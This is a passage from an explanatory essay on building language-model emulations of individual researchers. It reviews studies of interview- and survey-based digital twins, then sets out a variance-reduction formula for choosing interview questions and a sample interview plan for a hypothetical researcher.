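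Given only the interview, GPT-4o did less well on personality (0.80) and the economic games (0.66), which the team scored by correlation instead of accuracy. Opus 5.5 reached 0.95 on personality but only 0.48 on the games.

Ahn and colleagues criticised studies of this kind for not reporting how well typical answers alone would do. The latest version of the Stanford paper includes this baseline. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, or about 0.75 after normalisation. Opus 5.5 reached only 60.4% with a demographic description, but it reached 69.4% with the interview and 72.8% with the interview and survey answers. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Typical answers therefore account for most of the 0.88, but the interview still closed half the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

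Correlations across people also support the interviews, since giving everyone the same typical answer cannot raise them. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the simulations' correlation with participants averaged 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. (These are latent correlations, which estimate the relationship between the attitudes underlying the answers and are usually higher than ordinary correlations.) In the economic games, however, the correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the retest, and the simulations' errors were no smaller than those from guessing that everyone would play the average.

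To find out how much the transcripts revealed, the team had Opus 5.5 read 200 of them alongside the GSS questions. It judged that the average transcript stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answers to another 31%. On the remaining questions, the interview-based simulations beat the demographic ones by about five points, so an interview can help somewhat even when it neither states nor implies the answer. For political attitudes, the transcripts stated or implied only about a quarter of the answers. For the games, Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring the person's choice in just 5.5% of cases.

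### Longer records or closer questions

A longer interview of the same kind would probably add little. When the Stanford team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations kept about three quarters of their lead over simulations built from demographics.

Two researchers at the Technical University of Munich varied the amount of information more systematically in *Synthetic Personalities*, published in June 2026. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, and built digital twins of 500 members with three small open models. The twins answered 183 held-out questions. At the first of five depths, the prompt contained only 38 basic facts about the person. The researchers then added a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the person's answers to 728 other questions. Qwen 3 had the highest correlation when it received the raw questions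 and answers and reasoned before replying:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| Plus 25% of answers | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| Plus 50% | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| Plus 75% | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| Plus 100% | 0.767 | 0.590 |

Going from 75% to 100% raised the correlation by an average of just 0.006 across all the models and set-ups. The researchers had added the most varied questions first, but adding questions in random order gave much the same curve, so the order doesn't seem to explain the diminishing returns.

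With all the answers available, raw questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a model-written summary in every comparison, by up to 9.8 points. One woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. Summarising the Stanford interviews lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, perhaps because spoken answers contain fewer exact ratings to lose.

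The German correlation of 0.590 is three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found in their mega-study of American twins. The Munich researchers favor the explanation that the German questions reveal more about individuals than the personality and ability tests in the American records do. Another explanation is that the German twins had an easier task. The researchers randomly divided one pool of questions between the prompt and the test, so both covered the same ten subjects, and the prompt would usually have included questions similar to a test question about someone's job or home. Many of the mega-study's questions came from new experiments on subjects the records barely covered.

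Some evidence suggests that emulations are more accurate when the test questions are close to the subjects covered in the personal data. In the German study, Qwen 3 reached a correlation of 0.299 with only basic facts about each person, twice the 0.145 that demographics gave in the mega-study. About two thirds of the German test questions concerned migration, housing, employment or income, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. The Stanford results, which compare tasks using the same people and transcripts, show a similar pattern. After correction for inconsistent answers, the correlation was 0.66 on ordered GSS questions but 0.19 in the games, about which the interviews contained almost nothing. However, games measure behaviour as well as opinion, which could also explain some of the difference. A better test would remove every question on a subject from the German prompt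 and measure how far the correlation falls.

If closeness is the main cause, Nadia's builder should not expect a correlation near 0.6 on licensing from an interview about her career and her mathematics. The interview would have to include questions about licensing or a topic close to it.

### Which question to ask next

A good question reduces the builder's uncertainty about many topics at once, including topics the interview never reaches. The formulas for silent topics give a way to measure this. If two positions have a correlation of *ρ*, an exact answer about one removes a share *ρ*² of the variance in the other. Adding up the reductions gives the value of asking about topic *j*:

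value of *j* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ² / (*c*ⱼⱼ + *σ*ⱼ²)

The sum runs over all topics on which people will use the emulation, including *j*. The weight *v*ᵢ is the importance of topic *i*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the researcher's positions on *i* and *j* given what the builder already knows, *c*ⱼⱼ is the remaining variance on *j*, and *σ*ⱼ² is the noise in the answer. The builder asks the question with the highest value, updates the covariances and repeats.

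Suppose three topics matter equally: how soon dangerous AI will arrive, whether to license developers, and whether companies should publish their models' weights. Each position has a variance of 1, so there are three units of uncertainty. Views on timing correlate 0.6 with views on each of the other two topics, which correlate 0.3 with each other. If answers contain no noise, one question removes the following amounts:

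| Question | From timing | From licensing | From publishing weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.72 |
| Licensing | 0.36 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.45 |
| Publishing weights | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1 | 1.45 |

A builder who can ask only one question should ask about timing. With two questions, the best pair is to ask about licensing and about publishing weights, which leaves 0.45 units of uncertainty, compared with 0.63 for timing and either of the others. Choosing questions one at a time is convenient but can miss the best set, so a builder who knows how long the interview will last should compare whole sets where possible.

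A fourth topic of equal importance might be whether a popular safety benchmark measures anything useful. If views on it are uncorrelated with views on the other three topics, even exact answers to the three original questions would leave its full unit of uncertainty, so the interviewer can learn the researcher's view only by asking. After the question about timing, asking about the benchmark removes a whole unit of uncertainty, while asking about licensing removes only 0.65, so the benchmark question should come second.

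The formula has a serious weakness for unusual researchers. It gives little value to topics on which nearly everyone agrees, because their variance is small. If a field's views have an SD of 5 on one question and 20 on another, the first has a sixteenth of the variance. Yet a researcher's considered dissent from a settled view may be the reason for emulating them. A checklist of widely accepted claims can reveal such dissent. If 95% of the field accepts each of 40 claims, the average researcher will reject two of them, and finding out which two takes a few minutes.

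The builder also needs the covariances, but few fields have suitable surveys for estimating them. Simulated colleagues could supply rough estimates, but they would overstate how strongly opinions correlate. In the Stanford study, correlations between pairs of GSS answers were 1.7 times as strong among simulations based on interviews and surveys as among real people, and 2.8 times as strong among those based on demographics. Because the formula squares the covariances, those errors would make an answer seem three to eight times as informative about another topic as it is. The builder would then skip questions that Nadia needed to answer. It would be safer to reduce the simulated correlations substantially before using them.

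### Evidence on choosing questions

Choosing questions only because people disagree about them doesn't seem to help. The Munich researchers ranked theirs by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers spread over the options, and twins built from the top-ranked questions did no better than twins built from random ones. Entropy measures uncertainty about a single question but not how that question relates to other topics, which the covariances capture. The researchers did not test a ranking based on covariance or relevance.

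Selecting answers by relevance has worked better. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether members of the Twin-2K-500 panel would buy particular products. A language model proposed six traits that might matter. The system kept two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, because they improved predictions for a small group of people. It drew its evidence for them from seven of each person's survey answers and learned a rule for when each trait should count. On new people and new products, GPT-5.4 nano was right 62.3% of the time with the seven answers and the rule, compared with 57.3% with the full record. Against answers people gave in a later wave, the same predictions were right 62.6% and 55.8% of the time.

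However, the system had learned from 400 real purchase decisions, and the rule may have contributed more than the choice of answers. Participants agreed with themselves 85% of the time, so most of the gap remained.

*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used interviews of 15 to 25 minutes with 19 staff members of after-school programmes to predict their answers about why they exercise. An interview's relevance seemed to matter more than its length, though 19 people are too few to establish this firmly.

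A language model can also choose questions during the conversation. The Stanford interviewer had 99 scripted questions with a time limit for each. After every reply, GPT-4o read notes on the person and the latest part of the transcript, then either asked a follow-up or moved on. It asked about 82 follow-ups per interview. In a pilot with 35 interviews, ten of them by people, simulations predicted GSS answers equally well whether they were built from the AI's transcripts or the human interviewers'.

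The interviewer in the Stanford study asked follow-ups to get a fuller answer to the current question. When a person mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire, for example, it would ask about favourite trails. This isn't an efficient way to learn someone's opinions about anything else. An interviewer for Nadia could instead run a draft emulation after each reply, sample its answers on the remaining topics, and look for the question most likely to narrow the range of those answers. The Stanford study didn't test such a design.

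### A plan for Nadia

The builder first lists the problems people intend to use the emulation for and breaks them into topics. The builder then searches Nadia's corpus for each topic and marks whether there is a direct statement, related material or nothing relevant. For topics with only related material, the builder can swap Nadia's corpus for a typical colleague's to see whether that material affects a draft emulation's answers.

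Before choosing any interview questions, the builder should randomly reserve some silent topics for testing. The formula tends to leave out topics that the other answers already predict well, so testing on the leftover topics would make the emulation look better than it is. Nadia also answers questions on the reserved topics, but her answers never enter the corpus.

She can complete the checklist of widely accepted claims at home. A two-hour session could then run as follows:

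| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Positions on 60 topics, 20 of them reserved for testing | 30 |
| Reasons for ten of the other positions | 50 |
| Two unfamiliar problems | 40 |

For the first part, Nadia gives each position as a number with a range. Analysts who collect expert judgements often ask for ranges, and here a wide range is a reason for the builder not to rely too heavily on the answer. Exact positions are useful even if the interview also covers her reasoning. On political attitudes in the Stanford study, Opus 5.5 was right 67% of the time when given the interview, 69% when given people's other survey answers and 71% when given both.

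The interviewer should ask for reasons next, because a number alone doesn't show how far a view extends. Suppose Nadia puts licensing at 30 and explains that any regulator would depend on experts from the largest companies. That reason also bears on safety inspections and government testing, so the emulation could apply it there. The interviewer should also ask which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them. If she rejected compulsory incident reports because companies would hide their worst failures, her answer also gives some evidence of her view of voluntary disclosure. Asking what would change her mind helps show where her argument stops applying. None of these studies tested whether reasons carry over to new topics better than bare positions do, so the reserved questions should include some that her stated reasons bear on.

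In the last part, the interviewer gives Nadia two problems she hasn't seen before, such as a flawed research proposal from outside her specialism, and records her thinking aloud. The Stanford team suggests that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when incentives are involved, which would help explain the poor results on the games. A researcher's account of her own method could have the same fault. She might say she always checks the data first, then spend ten minutes attacking the proposal's research question. The recording should include the ideas she drops as well as her conclusion, and the builder should give the emulation the transcript rather than a summary.

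Twenty reserved answers allow only a crude check. A test on that many topics has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between the emulation's departures from the field and Nadia's real ones only if the true correlation is about 0.6, and a correlation that high would be an excellent result.

### Problems without a name, hasty answers and changing views

An interviewer can't ask about a problem nobody has thought of, and the formula can't assign a covariance to it. The reasons and unfamiliar problems in the interview are meant to cover such cases indirectly, but they may fail when a new problem calls for an idea Nadia hasn't had yet. One way to check is to have a colleague invent problems after the builder finishes the emulation, then compare its answers with Nadia's. Even so, the problems a colleague can invent this month are probably closer to those in the interview than the problems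 research will raise in five years.

Nadia may also make up an opinion on the spot because the interviewer expects one. The emulation would repeat this passing thought as if it were a settled view. In the formula, a hasty answer has a high noise variance. If that variance is 3, the question about timing removes only 1.72/4, or 0.43 units, and a considered answer about licensing removes more than three times as much. The interviewer can ask whether she had thought about the topic before, let her say she has no view, and send her the harder questions a few days in advance.

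Asking a question again later helps to separate firm opinions from improvised ones, but after a short gap, answers can look firmer than they are. When the Stanford participants answered 131 GSS questions twice, two weeks apart, the average correlation between their answers was 0.81. In earlier surveys that questioned people every two years, the estimated reliability of the same questions was 0.73, after allowing for real changes of opinion. The team suspects that some participants remembered their first answers, or that answering online made people more consistent. A longer gap or different wording would make it harder for Nadia to repeat her first answers from memory.

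Considered views change too. The same earlier surveys suggest that most Americans' underlying positions on GSS topics hardly move in two years, with stability of about 0.92 or higher for two thirds of the questions. Researchers may change their minds faster in a field where new evidence appears every year. Suppose Nadia's position correlates at 0.9 with her position a year later, and her views keep drifting at that rate. After three years, the correlation with her interview answer is 0.73, so that answer accounts for only 53% of the variance in her current view.

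The builder should therefore date every answer and give old ones less weight. Nadia's statements about what would change her mind can show which topics to revisit first. If she said she would support licensing once independent laboratories could test the largest models, and they now can, the builder should ask her about licensing again before the emulation answers another question on it.
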